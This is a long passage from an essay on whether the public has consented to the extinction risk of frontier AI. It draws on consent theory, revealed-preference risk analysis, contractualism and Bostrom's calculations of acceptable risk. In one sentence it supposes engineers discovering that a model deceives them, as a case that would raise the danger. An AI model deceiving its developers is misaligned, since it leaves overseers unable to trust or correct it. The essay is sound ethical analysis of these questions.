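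David Hume argued in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that staying in a country shows consent to its government only if a person could leave, and that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no such choice. He compared this to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the sea and drown to leave.

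Giving up ChatGPT is much easier than leaving a ship in mid-ocean, but a person who gives it up still faces the risk of extinction from AI, now without the benefit of using the product.

### When conduct counts as consent

Hume's example shows that tacit consent can fail, but some tacit consent is real. The American philosopher A. John Simmons explained the difference in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He imagines a chairman who tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everybody has agreed to the change. Their silence counts as consent because they know that consent is at issue, they have a clear time and an easy way to object, and objecting would not seriously harm them.

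A ChatGPT user meets some of these conditions for some purposes. When she opens an account, she knows that she is accepting a contract and that she can close the page instead. Refusing is bearable for most people, who managed without ChatGPT until November 2022. So she has probably agreed to the ordinary terms of the service, including the chance that it gives her a wrong answer. But she cannot tell from signing up that she is also being asked to accept a risk of extinction. If Simmons's chairman later announced that the board's silence had authorised him to sell the company, the members would rightly say that they had agreed only to meet on Tuesday. She also has no recognised way to refuse the larger risk. If she closes her account, OpenAI cannot tell whether she is protesting or has found a cheaper chatbot, and it will keep building AI either way.

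People who use Google Search may never have chosen to use its AI features. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described users as adopting "one seamless search experience" across AI Overviews, the written answers that appear above the links, and AI Mode, a conversational version of search. By November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described those features and traditional Search as becoming a single product. Someone who has used Google Search for twenty years and now gets an AI answer has done nothing new from which we could infer her agreement. She could switch to another search engine, but she would first have to realise that continuing to use Google counted as agreeing.

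A worker whose employer requires AI is closer to Hume's peasant. More than two million businesses use OpenAI's models, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says it has more than 1 billion active users*. An employee at one of them may know exactly what she is using and dislike it, but she could lose her job for refusing, so her use reflects her employer's decision. A defender could answer that by taking the job she agreed to follow reasonable instructions. That agreement may oblige her to use the software, but it doesn't authorize her employer to accept a risk to her life from systems that neither of them will ever operate.

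Someone who has never used AI has done nothing we could interpret as consent, so anyone who claims she consented has to rely on her failure to object. Her silence doesn't meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. Nobody told her that silence would count or gave her a deadline for objecting, and a farmer in rural Chad has no obvious office to complain to. The idea that silence is consent makes no sense for infants.

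Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, addressed this argument under the heading "Our use is our consent" in a 2024 article on whether AI companies need the public's permission. Samuel replied that consent normally means informed consent, and that many users know little about the technology's downsides, such as the electricity it consumes. People also use products under pressure. Samuel, for example, is on X, formerly Twitter, only because it seems important for a journalist's work.

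Under Simmons's test, pressure invalidates consent only when refusing would be extremely harmful to the person who refuses. A journalist who stays off X is at a disadvantage, but probably not an extreme one. People consent to many things they would avoid if they could afford to, including most jobs. Samuel's better reply is that even if using an AI system counts as consent to that system, it is not consent to the larger project of building a machine that surpasses humans at reasoning in general.

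### What a user has agreed to, and for whom

Someone who buys aspirin accepts a small risk of a stomach ulcer, but not the risks of whatever drug the manufacturer develops next, even though her money helps develop it. AI users are in the same position, except that the product that might endanger them could differ much more from the one they know. Most of them have never used the most capable existing systems. On the day Alphabet announced its billion users, it restricted its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. According to Rijo, free Gemini accounts had lost access to all but the lightest model earlier that month.

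The defence that AI is different because users know that their custom pays for more powerful successors is only partly true. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI*, from earlier in 2026, counted over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, so about one in 18 paid for a subscription. Business customers brought in more than 40 per cent of revenue. Investors also fund the company, and Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* reported in September that it planned to raise another $30 billion. Search and related services supplied about half of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue for the quarter, based on figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The earnings documents gave no revenue for the Gemini app.

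Free users help AI companies indirectly, because a large audience attracts investors and advertisers. But helping to bring something about is different from permitting it. A customer who knowingly funds a dangerous project can still object to it, though she may share the blame if it goes wrong. Someone can consistently use a chatbot at work and want governments to ban superintelligence, since a ban would slow development and one person's cancelled subscription would not. The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that many Americans are in roughly this position.

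A more promising argument might be that people who benefit from AI owe something in return, whether or not they consented. Simmons thought that Locke had confused consenting with owing something for benefits received, and that the highway traveller might have a debt of fairness without having agreed to anything. Nozick doubted that enjoying a benefit creates even this debt. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day of music and talk. Even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, he denied that you must give up a day when your turn comes. If AI users do owe a fair share of the costs, they can pay it in money, and it would be strange if fairness instead required them to accept a chance of death in return for help with a spreadsheet.

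Even if using an AI product counts as accepting its risks, users accept those risks only for themselves. If a billion people accept a risk that also falls on seven billion others, the others keep all the rights they had before, including the right not to be put at risk, if such a right exists.

A contract generally binds only the people who make it, and AI companies' terms of use follow this principle. OpenAI's December 2024 terms limit what a user can claim from the company to $100 or what the user paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. The limit does not apply to people who haven't accepted the terms. The terms mention third parties mainly as people who might sue, and require business customers to cover OpenAI's losses if outsiders bring claims over how those businesses used the service. Google's 2024 terms describe its relationship with the user and state that they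 create no legal rights for anyone else. A company therefore cannot cite even a billion accepted contracts as evidence that anyone else agreed to the risks of its products.

### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

Even if using a product is not consent, the behaviour of millions of people might show what level of risk they find acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had run a nuclear reactor company, tried to measure this in his 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He reasoned that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and cost "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps", so one could infer the acceptable level of risk from accident statistics. This method became known as revealed preference. For each activity, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and valued the benefit in money, using either what people spent on the activity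 or what it added to their income.

Starr separated voluntary risks, which people judge by their own values and can adjust, from involuntary ones, where a controlling body sets the options. A man who moves to the suburbs accepts more time on dangerous roads, and can move back if the traffic gets worse. He has much less say in how an electricity company generates his power. Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones offering the same benefit. He also found that the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

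On this definition, bad advice from a chatbot is mostly a voluntary risk for the person who asks for it. Extinction is an involuntary risk even for that person, because the developers decide how much of it she bears. Suppose frontier AI carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in a given year. That is just over one in a million per hour, about the rate at which disease killed Americans in Starr's data. He thought this rate was a yardstick for the voluntary risks people would take, such as skiing, so an involuntary risk with a similar benefit would have to be about 1,000 times smaller to be acceptable. But a defender of AI could use the cube rule to argue that a benefit ten times as large would make up the difference. Starr's numbers are therefore of little use without an agreed figure for the benefits of AI.

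Harry Otway and Jerome Cohen reworked Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions and on how he handled the figures. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues then asked people directly. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), 76 participants recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally considered the current risks unacceptably high, even though society had supposedly accepted them. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it is enough to show that people can live with a risk without finding it acceptable.

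Fischhoff and another group of colleagues explained why in the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options that carry risks, rather than the risks themselves. A commuter who drives because there is no train has chosen her best available option, but she might have taken a train with half the risk if there were one. Companies are building more powerful AI systems whether or not any one person uses a chatbot, so using one doesn't show what that person would choose if stopping development were an option. Starr himself warned that authorities or dogma could influence how much involuntary risk the public accepts, which is a serious problem for a method that treats acceptance as evidence.

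### Markets and elections

Defenders of the companies can concede most of this and reply that no technology has ever met such a standard. Nobody sought the world's consent before building the first power stations or cars. People chose whether to buy electricity and cars, and elected governments added rules as the dangers became clear. On this view, markets and elections are the only form of consent any technology has had, so critics who find them inadequate for AI should also find them inadequate for electricity.

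This has some force as an argument about what companies may do, for the reason Häggström gave against individual vetoes. Elections have an advantage over markets because people who never buy the product can vote. An American who dislikes frontier AI can support candidates who would restrict it, and if they lose, her own country has still given her a fair hearing. But the reply began as a claim that people had agreed to the risks, and it has become a claim that companies need no more agreement than they already have.

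Samuel answers that earlier inventors may have gone ahead without asking partly because it was so hard to consult large numbers of people before modern communications, and that their inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity. When technologies did pose that threat, governments negotiated restrictions such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. These treaties are good precedents for restraint but weaker ones for consent, since some governments already had the weapons when they made them. A bigger problem for the defenders is that markets and legislatures work by the trial and error that Starr relied on, and extinction would end that process.

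Voters have also judged technology directly, as well as through what they buy and which party they elect. In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to open a nuclear power station already built at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The government did not infer voters' answer from their use of electricity. Just over half of the voters said no, and the station never opened.

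## Whether a risk can be justified to each person without asking them

A company that cannot show people agreed to a risk may still argue that they would agree if they thought it through. Or it might make the more cautious claim that nobody could reasonably object. If either argument works, developers could go ahead without asking anyone. Philosophers have tested both arguments, mostly on cases involving vaccines, aeroplanes and trapped miners.

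### What people would have agreed to

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about fluoridation). In the 1970s he criticised John Rawls for deriving principles of justice from a contract that people would make if they did not know their place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose a woman would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. The fact that she would have agreed on Monday does not entitle you to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

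Dworkin also suspected that talk of hypothetical agreement usually hides some other argument. In his example, card players find in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One wants to deal again, and tells the player who is winning that he would have agreed to this if they had discussed it beforehand. The underlying argument is that dealing again is fair, and the first player could have made it without mentioning an agreement nobody made.

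Cynthia Stark argued in "Hypothetical Consent and Justification" (2000) that hypothetical consent cannot bind people as a signature does, but may still help to justify a rule. On this view, a company could not tell people that they had committed themselves to bearing a risk, but it might claim that imposing the risk was justified.

Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates two things people value in running their own lives. Sovereignty is having the final say, and nonalienation is roughly living in a way that fits your deepest commitments. A surgeon can't give an unconscious patient the final say, but he can respect her commitments by doing what she would have wanted. Once she wakes up, he has to ask her, even if she would have said yes. Most of the people whom frontier AI exposes to risk are like the patient once she is awake, since a company could ask a great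 many of them, though not all.

### One person's objection at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. His contractualism does not depend on predicting what anyone would say. In his view, a person may object to a principle only because of what it does to her, not because of its combined effect on many people. Her objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

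In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none of them has an objection nearly as strong as his, so the station must rescue him however many people are watching.

This test is easy to apply when everyone knows what will happen to whom. When there is only a risk, philosophers disagree about when to weigh people's objections. Ex ante contractualists weigh them before anyone knows the outcome, so a one-in-1,000 chance of death counts as a thousandth of a death. Ex post contractualists weigh them by the harms and benefits people end up with, so the objection of the person who dies counts in full.

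### A million children

Suppose a disease will kill one in every 1,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine prevents it but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the child who receives it. Among a million children, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 without the vaccine and one with it. The vaccine cuts each child's chance of dying about a thousandfold, so an ex ante contractualist approves. An ex post contractualist probably approves too. A child killed by the vaccine has the strongest possible objection to it, but the children who would otherwise have died of the disease have an equally strong objection to withholding it, and Scanlon let numbers break such ties.

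The two versions conflict when the alternative is less bad than death. Frick (2015) devised the standard example in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will certainly kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them, and the factory can make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection, but any child it fails to protect will die.

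About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, and at least one death is practically certain. A child who dies has a stronger objection than any child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists seem to have to choose the first vaccine and leave a million children with a paralysed leg. Ex ante contractualists choose the second. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains why using a scale from 0 for death to 10 for a life in full health. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the first vaccine gives every child 8 and the second gives every child an expected 9.99.

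Frick's main argument for the ex ante view starts with a single child. A guardian who cared only about her would choose the second vaccine, and it is hard to see what besides her interests should guide the choice. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors can truthfully tell each family, including the bereaved ones, that they did what was best for that child given what they knew. Scanlon first defended the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

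Scanlon's original worry was that the ex ante view would allow terrible rules. A rule that let scientists pick a few people at random for painful and dangerous experiments, whether or not they were willing, might improve everybody's prospects because medicine would advance and hardly anyone would be picked. Frick replies with what he calls a decomposition test. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes the test as requiring people to break a policy into stages and justify each voluntary act to everyone when they perform it. The experiments fail because somebody eventually has to hurt a particular unwilling person, and nobody can justify that to him. Vaccination passes because each injection still improves the prospects of the child about to receive it.

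Under this test, a company might justify starting to train a model on the grounds that the expected benefits to each person exceed the danger. If its engineers later find that the model deceives them, the danger to each person has gone up, and the company would need a new justification to release it.

### Precautions as well as prospects

Aaron James, another defender of the ex ante view, uses the example of ambulances. Most people accept that ambulances may break traffic rules, even though an ambulance might run them over, because each of them may someday need to reach a hospital quickly. James thinks this reason is enough to justify the exemption, even apart from the reduction in total deaths.

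In *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk*, James (2015) argues that imposing a systemic risk, such as financial collapse or ecological calamity, can be unjust even if no harm follows and no one in particular is to blame. He explains this with a shared duty of "Collective Due Care", which arguably rules out deciding purely by total costs and benefits. According to *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), James thinks fairness requires society to take reasonably available precautions so that everyone who bears the risk can expect to benefit on balance.

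Showing that everyone is better off in expectation with an AI system than without it is not enough to justify its risk to each person, because the company could still have skipped a safety measure that it could easily have taken. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai makes the related point that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. If developers could get most of the same benefits more safely by waiting ten years, someone could accept that AI is a good bet and still object to building it now.

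### The victim nobody can name

Ex ante contractualists treat people differently depending on whether anyone knows who they are. In Frick's example, a third vaccine is certain to save 999,000 children and certain to fail for 1,000 others whom the doctors can name. The named children can object to certain death, so Frick rejects this vaccine in favour of the one that leaves children with paralysed legs. Rüger then supposes that the computer holding the names breaks down. The same children will still die, but every child now appears to have a 999-in-1,000 chance of survival, so Frick must allow the vaccine. Rüger cannot see how losing the names could make it permissible.

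In Rüger's other example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them bulletproof. He will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, in which case flying glass will permanently disfigure their occupants and reduce the value of each one's life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would say to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. As far as anyone can tell, it is then in every hostage's interest for you to let one of them die. Rüger objects that this sacrifices a life to spare other people fairly minor injuries, which contractualists had set out to avoid.

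Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to repair the ex ante view by counting a risk as shared only if it is still a matter of chance who will suffer. On this view, if a person's genes already ensure that a policy will kill him, his objection has full strength even if nobody knows he is the one who will die.

None of this makes much difference in the case of extinction, because everyone would die. It matters more for the harms AI might do if everyone survives. A company may not know which workers will lose their jobs, but some workers are already almost certain to lose theirs, and the company's ignorance doesn't improve their chances.

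Frick's view also has trouble with large numbers. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped man, because his certain death outweighs a two-point reduction in anyone else's risk. The comparison between individuals stays the same if there are a million other miners and the safety work would save 20,000 lives, so Frick's view would still favour the trapped man. Frick admits that this goes too far and that we must then also appeal to other moral principles, such as concern for people's well-being in general. Rüger answers that ex post contractualists could use the same remedy for their own difficulties, and that a theory that needs it so often is not worth much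 by itself.

Suikkanen tries to combine ex ante and ex post contractualism. He judges by outcomes, as ex post contractualists do, but lets people object to having lived under a risk as well as to what happened to them. If someone plays Russian roulette on you, you can object to the risk even if the chamber is empty, and to the injury as well if the gun fires. Every child given the first vaccine can object both to the paralysed leg and to having faced a certainty of it. A child who dies from the second suffers a worse harm but had faced only a one-in-1,000 risk of it. If living under a serious risk counts for enough, the objection to the first vaccine is stronger, and Suikkanen can recommend the second.

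Suikkanen points out that different weights give different versions of his view, and that one of them will match whatever answer we think is right. He considers this an advantage, but it is less useful for AI, where people disagree about the answer and would therefore choose different weights.

### Fifty cents for an arm

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers what the people who benefit from flying owe Jeb, an Amish farmer who will never fly and who loses an arm when debris falls from a passing aeroplane. Jeb is one of ten million people living under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so we should expect about ten such accidents. Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would make up for Jeb's loss.

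They could pay $500,000 to each person the debris injures, or they could pay everyone at risk fifty cents in advance and nothing after an injury. Both schemes are worth fifty cents to each person beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment were a dollar, she would have to prefer the second. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that he has already been paid his fifty cents. An ex post contractualist can say that flying is permissible only if Jeb receives the full $500,000.

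Endörfer concedes that no payment can make up for death. If flying will foreseeably kill someone on the ground, and stopping it would do nobody comparable harm, he thinks we should perhaps not route flights over people's homes. But he calls a harm foreseeable only if the chance that at least one person will suffer it is close to 1. Ex post contractualists may discount less likely harms by their improbability. Debris that is almost sure to kill a farmer somewhere therefore counts as a foreseeable harm, while a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone may be discounted, even though extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

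### When everyone would die together

The odd result arises because, with an extinction-level risk, either everyone dies or no one does. Steuwer illustrates this with examples in which a government can avert a disaster either by releasing a hazard that will make a Florida man, Bob Johnson, lose his leg, or by exposing each of 40 million Californians to a one-in-40-million risk of death. In one version, exactly one Californian, chosen by a giant roulette wheel in the sky, will die. In another, the government releases a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing every Californian and is otherwise harmless.

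The expected number of deaths is one in both versions. With the wheel, someone is certain to die, so an ex post contractualist gives that person's objection full weight and sacrifices Bob's leg. With the gas, probably nobody will die, and even the unluckiest Californian can object only to a one-in-40-million chance of death. Steuwer concludes that an ex post contractualist should release the gas, as an ex ante contractualist would, so the two views no longer differ.

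An extinction-level risk is like the gas case on a larger scale. The supposedly stricter ex post view gives no extra protection against it, and on both views the strength of your objection depends on your own chance of dying. Your objection is very strong if that chance is 10 per cent, but at one in a million it is as weak as an objection to a Sunday drive, although the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Kent could multiply the chance by the population to show what was wrong with the colliders, but a strict contractualist may not add up people's objections. She could appeal to the sheer loss of life, as Frick does for the miners, but she would then be relying on total harm rather than on what she could justify to each person.

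Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that contractualists should not want to treat equal expected losses alike. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box. Contractualists owe justification to actual people, and if you fired and the box turned out to be empty, you would have endangered a real person for the sake of nobody. Zameska acknowledges the drawback that you would apparently have to destroy the box even if it might contain 100 people.

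On this reasoning, people alive today have a stronger claim than people who may never be born. That would make it harder for a company to justify endangering the living by pointing to the happiness of later generations. But its critics could not object on behalf of the generations that extinction would prevent, and many people consider the loss of those generations the worst thing about extinction.

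Extinction also removes the people who would normally justify the risk. After the second vaccine, the 999,000 healthy children could tell a bereaved family what they themselves would have lost under the other choice. Steuwer tests justifications by imagining the American president apologizing to a victim of the policy and explaining that other people's complaints were stronger. After an extinction, neither the president nor the victim would be alive for that conversation. This doesn't refute the justification, since it had to be good when the company acted. But if it rested on a mistake, such as a tenfold underestimate of the danger, nobody would be left to point it out.

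### When some people lose

Frick's argument from the single child works only if the risk is a good bet for every person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that frontier AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises everybody's life to 10 on Rüger's scale. Everyone then has an expected 9. A person whose life would otherwise be worth 7 gains, and the company can tell her that it acted in her interest. A person at 9.5 loses, and it cannot tell him that. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off in years of life, with answers that vary by age.)

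Once anyone loses, the company has to argue instead that stopping would burden somebody else more. Suppose a dying patient is at 1, and AI is sure to cure her if it doesn't kill everyone. Her expected value rises to 9, so she would lose 8 points under a ban, whereas the man at 9.5 would lose only half a point if the company went ahead. Her objection to a ban is therefore much stronger than his objection to going ahead. Because contractualists do not add objections together, hers would still be stronger if she were the only patient and eight billion people were in his position. The rule against adding objections, which was meant to protect Jones from the football fans, would let one patient's need justify putting everyone else in danger.

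The result depends on the figures. If AI has only a one-in-twenty chance of curing her in time and otherwise leaves her as she is, she loses about 0.3 from a ban, and the man's objection is stronger. A contractualist could also allow some adding up of different people's complaints. Steuwer accepts this where the smaller complaints are serious enough to be relevant to the larger one, and a one-in-ten chance of death is surely relevant to a death.

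People also differ in how much risk they will accept for the same stakes. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that ex ante contractualists ignore this, and that some people could reasonably reject the level of risk these views allow. A cautious person may prefer a certain 8 to a 90 per cent chance of 10, although the gamble is worth 9 on average, and it is hard to call her unreasonable when the other 10 per cent is a chance of death. Scharding proposes adjusting the theory to individual risk preferences. Doing that for AI would first require finding out what those preferences are.

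### Whether a good justification replaces asking

Surgeons need a patient's permission even when there are good reasons to operate and refusing would perhaps be foolish. Contractualists can explain this within their theory. People have strong reasons to want control over their own bodies, so they could reasonably reject a principle that let surgeons operate without asking. They could also reasonably reject a principle that gave every pedestrian a veto over traffic, because of the paralysis problem. So whether a risk needs consent depends on how much people lose when they aren't asked and how burdensome it would be to ask them.

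With frontier AI, giving each person a veto and letting a company proceed without consent would both impose very large burdens. A veto would let one person stop a project that might save millions of lives. But a principle that allowed a company to risk everyone's life whenever it judged the bet a good one for them would take away all their control over the matter, and the company would be judging its own case. Endörfer accepts that people can reject some kinds of conduct, including conduct that threatens their autonomy, however generously the person responsible compensates them. He quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's warning that compensation could become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". A company could use a favourable calculation in the same way, to avoid consulting the people it puts at risk.

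A sound justification probably removes the need for each person's consent, but not the need to ask people at all. Contractualism does not settle what form the asking should take. Steuwer insists that the theory concerns whether an act is justifiable, not whether anyone has justified it, and that it includes objections nobody has raised. Zameska mentions the philosopher Kim's dissenting argument that contractualists should require real dialogue. Even someone who sides with Steuwer has to find out what people's objections are, and a company that works them out alone is likely to miss some.

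### What a lay panel could add

A lay panel could test a company's justification by looking for objections the company had overlooked. A member who cares for a disabled son might ask who would look after him if her income disappeared. Another might accept the company's estimate of the danger and still refuse to take the risk, which would be evidence of the differences that Scharding describes. If a panel heard the best case for the project and found no serious objection, that would be some evidence that nobody could reasonably reject it. But it would not amount to anyone else's consent, and a panel could also refuse for bad reasons.

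Unlike most panels, a panel with this job would have to give its members' reasons more weight than the vote tally. A contractualist looks for the strongest single objection, so one member with a very good reason could prevail over 99 with weak ones. The members would need to write down their reasons and examine each other's. Choosing members by lottery would also be a problem, because the person with the strongest objection may belong to a small group. A panel of 100 has only about a one-in-ten chance of including anyone from a group that makes up one person in 1,000, so the organisers would have to look for such people and invite them as witnesses.

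## Calculations of how much extinction risk a person would accept

An ex ante contractualist must work out what a person stands to gain and lose from frontier AI before calling it a good bet for her. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, attempts a detailed version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Russell and others have drawn.

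Bostrom thinks everyone alive today is in roughly the position of a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass, she might live several more months, but her small daily risk of death adds up. The operation could kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within a few decades, but a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted might cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves aside the future generations that extinction would prevent.

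### From life expectancy to a threshold

Someone who faces the same chance of dying every year, m, can expect to live another 1/m years. A yearly chance of one in 40 means 40 years, which is about the average that people alive today have left. Bostrom also gives each year a quality weight, q, so that a year in good health can count for more than a year in pain. Without superintelligence, a person can expect q₀/m₀ quality-weighted years. If developers launch it now, with a probability x that it immediately kills everyone, she can expect (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. The launch gives her more than she would otherwise have if

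x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the quality of life stayed the same, the threshold would then be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence did not affect ageing and only raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

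Bostrom's tables give such figures under the title "Acceptable AI-risk", but he has since told critics that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He meant only that, if his assumptions hold, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level. He also warns in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

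In a footnote, Bostrom also allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the survivors 1,400 years each would therefore meet the threshold. Each person's prospects beforehand would be the same as under a 96 per cent chance of extinction, yet almost anyone would call the launch mass murder. Bostrom has answered that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that letting technology advance is not, even when the expected results match. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that a person's life expectancy does not determine what others may do to her.

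### Discounting, risk aversion and delay

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Bostrom's medium setting discounts future years at 3 per cent annually. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now, and 1,400 are worth about 33. This lowers the threshold in the simple model from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

People also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom imagines a coin toss in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you at once. Someone who only wanted to maximise life expectancy would be indifferent, but few people would take the bet. He models this reluctance by assuming that the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. In his medium case, value grows in proportion to length raised to the power 0.74. People with those preferences would toss the coin only if it had at least a 60 per cent chance of landing heads.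 Adding the 3 per cent discount rate lowers the extinction risk they would accept to about 35 per cent. Bostrom takes the exponent from health economics, where researchers presumably asked about lifespans that people actually have, so it is hard to know how much anyone would value a thousandth year of life.

The drop from 97 to 35 per cent comes entirely from changing the person's attitudes, because the AI's danger and benefits stay the same.

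Developers could also delay launch to do more safety work. Bostrom supposes that this work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's improvement in safety outweighs the chance of dying during that year. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If it shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the average person should wait a little over nine years, until it reaches 19 per cent. If it halves every year, she should wait just under four years, until it is about 3 per cent. If it shrinks by only 1 per cent a year, she should want a launch at once, because she would probably die before waiting helped her much.

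In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that researchers will make the fastest progress once they have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause, usually for some months or a few years, before using it widely. He also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule that the system is launched if it keeps passing safety tests and delayed if it keeps failing them. He points out that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to wait when the results are bad. Anyone who agreed to such a rule would have to trust the people applying it.

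The case for hurrying to build superintelligence would weaken if medicine made progress against ageing without it. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years would now.

### People with different amounts to lose

Almost everyone has more or fewer years left than the average. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everybody's life. A person with L years left then gains life expectancy if the risk is below 20/(L + 20), which is 71 per cent for an old woman with 8 years left and 24 per cent for a young man with 65. At a risk of 50 per cent, a launch would raise her life expectancy from 8 years to 14 and cut his from 65 to 42.5.

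The table compares them with the average person. The last column shows a scenario in which success brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. As in Bostrom's model, each person's yearly chance of death is treated as constant.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking if success adds 20 years | Highest risk worth taking if success brings 1,400 years | Risk at which to stop waiting and launch |
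|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 99% | 54% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 19% |
| 65 | 24% | 95% | 12% |

If a successful launch would give them 1,400 years of life, the old woman and the young man would both accept a very large risk rather than never launch. But they would still disagree about when to launch. If the risk today were 60 per cent, she should want to wait one year and he should want to wait fifteen, by which time she would have only about a 15 per cent chance of being alive.

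Bostrom thinks that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many moral theories recommend, the best date moves earlier still. He expects people's concern for their relatives to roughly cancel out, since old people might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people might prefer to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

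He also notes that the choice of decision-makers could bias the result. If the people in control are never very old or very sick, they may always have good personal reasons to wait, and each new group could postpone the launch again. A lay panel that matched the population by age would partly correct for this, although the sickest people could not attend.

Prioritizing the worst off may be a fair way to balance the old woman's interests against the young man's, but it doesn't give either of them authority over the other's life.

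### Growth instead of longer life

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculation comes from living longer, while *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) begins with higher consumption. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and asks how long a society should keep running it. He says his figures for the risk are "completely made up".

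Economists value a year of an American's life at around $250,000, about six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. The extra growth is worth 10 per cent of consumption, so the society should go ahead. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

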